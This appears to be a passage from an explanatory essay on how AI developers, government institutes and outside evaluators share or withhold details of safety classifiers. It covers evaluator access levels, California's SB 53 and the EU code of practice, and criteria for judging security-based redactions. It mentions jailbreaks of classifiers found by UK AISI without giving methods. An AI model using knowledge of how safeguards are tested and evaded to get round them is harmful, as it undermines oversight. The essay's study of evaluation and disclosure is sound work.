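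Access depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic calls the arrangement voluntary, and in September 2026 it launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving UK AISI access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that the institute therefore missed the period before launch when Anthropic could still change the safeguards. Only selected American organisations could use the model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that British officials saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic was "substantially scaling up" its work with US federal agencies, with dedicated staff and computing power. A safeguard can therefore receive close outside scrutiny in one country without receiving any in another.

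Information shared with government testers could leak through theft, carelessness or a tester changing jobs. A government might also want to keep a jailbreak for its own use. Anthropic quotes the US government's position that disclosing a newly found software vulnerability is in the national interest in "the vast majority of cases", so in some cases the government may decide not to disclose.

### Graded access for outside evaluators

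Independent evaluators usually get less access than government testers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what they learn about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three access levels.

| Access level | Use of the model | Information | When it might suit |
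|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | See some internal signals, such as the probabilities of words | Substantial | A release with a large jump in capability |
| AL3 | Inspect all internal signals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

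The information evaluators use to test what a model can do may include details of its safeguards. An evaluator who doesn't know how a classifier works may mistake a blocked answer for a lack of ability in the model. With more information, evaluators can also check a company's claims instead of repeating them.

Charnock and colleagues accept that giving evaluators deeper access creates risks. Evaluators who can retrain a model and inspect its classifiers will learn ways around them, which would help attackers if the findings leaked. A dishonest evaluator could misuse an unguarded model directly, and even an honest one who works for several companies could accidentally carry one company's methods to another.

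Charnock and colleagues propose precautions from other industries. A company can let evaluators run tests through a controlled interface without ever holding the model's weights. It can issue temporary accounts, record which files each person opens, and have evaluators read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. An evaluator could study a classifier's full constitution this way without taking a copy home. These precautions take staff time, and not every company has people who know how to set them up. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the risks, but they base this on experience with audits elsewhere, not on a trial with AI evaluators.

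Time may limit evaluators as much as information does. UK AISI and the research organisation Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. UK AISI's successful attack on that model's classifiers took months to develop, so even a well-informed test lasting a week could easily have missed the weakness.

Companies, regulators and customers all gain from better evaluations. Researchers with no relationship to a developer gain only what the evaluators publish.

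### What the law lets developers remove

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and has extra rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. These duties cover levels 2 and 3 in general terms, but don't require a company to publish a classifier's rules.

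A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, and keep the full text for five years. It can limit that description if the reason for the redaction requires it, so a company could still say very little about what it removed.

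The 2025 footnote on Constitutional Classifiers would fall short of the rule, because it justifies the omission without describing its character. The act didn't exist when Sharma and colleagues wrote the footnote, and it wouldn't cover a research paper of this kind. The rule also requires a company to say whether it is protecting the public or its trade secrets.

The company keeps any text it redacts and doesn't automatically share it with anyone, though the attorney general, who enforces the act, could presumably demand it in an investigation. The act doesn't require an outside audit. Large developers must describe their approach to using third parties, but a company could meet that requirement by describing a very limited role for them.

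California officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, officials may pass incident reports to other parts of government but must consider the risk to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from public records requests.

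A newly discovered jailbreak would usually not count as a critical incident, because the definition mostly requires actual harm. If Anthropic had learned of a universal jailbreak in its classifiers, it would have had no duty under this provision to tell the state unless someone had used it to cause a disaster. The act does guard against excessive secrecy by barring developers from making contracts that stop covered staff from telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

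The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and the drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 of them. Under the chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign must notify the EU's AI Office of their safety framework, which includes a high-level description of their safeguards, and report what they have put in place. The AI Act requires the AI Office to treat this information as confidential.

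The code also calls for companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can remove material to keep safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. These grounds for removal resemble California's, but the regulator starts with more information. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and access to models.

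The code also calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. It mentions best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes, which Charnock and colleagues interpret as matching their levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. A company could still argue that answers to requests and a few documents are enough, so whether a European evaluator sees a classifier's rules will depend on how the AI Office interprets "appropriate".

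### Checking a security reason

Charnock and colleagues note that information about design and training could help competitors as well as attackers. A classifier that costs almost nothing to run, for example, is valuable to any company with millions of users. Companies also have a reason to hide poor results. Readers can't see a developer's motives, but they can ask whether a withheld detail would help an attacker who can already probe the system, whether the developer could easily change it, and whether an independent party has seen it.

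| What someone has withheld | Would it help an attacker who can probe? | Is it cheap to change? | Has an independent party seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details missing from the 2025 classifier paper | Unclear, because the paper doesn't name them | Unclear | Probably, since government testers received detailed documents |
| The rules of Fable 5's biology classifier | Somewhat, by showing where the boundaries lie | No, it takes retraining | In part, since outside experts commented on the changes |
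| The code and attack strings from UK AISI's study | Yes, a great deal | No, the weakness has no simple repair | Yes, both companies reproduced the attack |
| The rise in false positives after Fable 5's June repair | Hardly at all | Does not apply | Unclear |
| The full text of the Forum's agreement | Hardly at all | Does not apply | Unclear |

UK AISI had strong reasons to leave out what it did. The material would save an attacker months, defenders can't quickly make it harmless, and the companies that needed it had it. The case for withholding the biology rules is also fairly good, but it is weaker because someone who sends enough requests could work out part of the boundary.

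Security concerns explain little of the withholding in the last two rows. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a repair blocks, say, 3% more harmless coding requests. Paying customers would want to know the figure, and a high one would look bad. The Forum may have legal or commercial reasons for keeping its contract private, but the contract presumably contains no jailbreaks. Neither case proves that anyone is hiding a weakness, but security is not a convincing explanation without a more specific argument.

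The case for withholding a detail depends partly on how long it would take to replace. A developer can replace a threshold in minutes, so a leak does little lasting damage and the developer can reasonably keep it secret. If replacing a detail takes weeks of retraining, publication is harder to undo, which is a stronger reason to withhold it. The developer should then also test the safeguard against people who have the detail, in case it leaks.

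An independent assessment is more credible when the assessor can report a bad result without the developer's permission. Government institutes come closer to this than bug bounty participants, whose agreements may stop them from discussing even repaired jailbreaks. The assessor's access also matters, because a tester who only sent requests to the finished product can judge how hard it is to attack but not whether the withheld details conceal a flaw.

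Who receives an unpublished detail can suggest why a developer withheld it from the public. If the developer shares it with competitors through the Forum, commercial secrecy is unlikely to be the reason. If it shares the detail with government testers but not with competitors, the reason could be either commercial secrecy or keeping the detail from attackers.

Developers could make these checks much easier at little risk. Sharma and colleagues could have said that they left out threshold values, or the proportions of their training data, and named the outside testers who had seen those details. An attacker already knows that a classifier has a threshold and training data, so learning which details the paper omits would hardly help.
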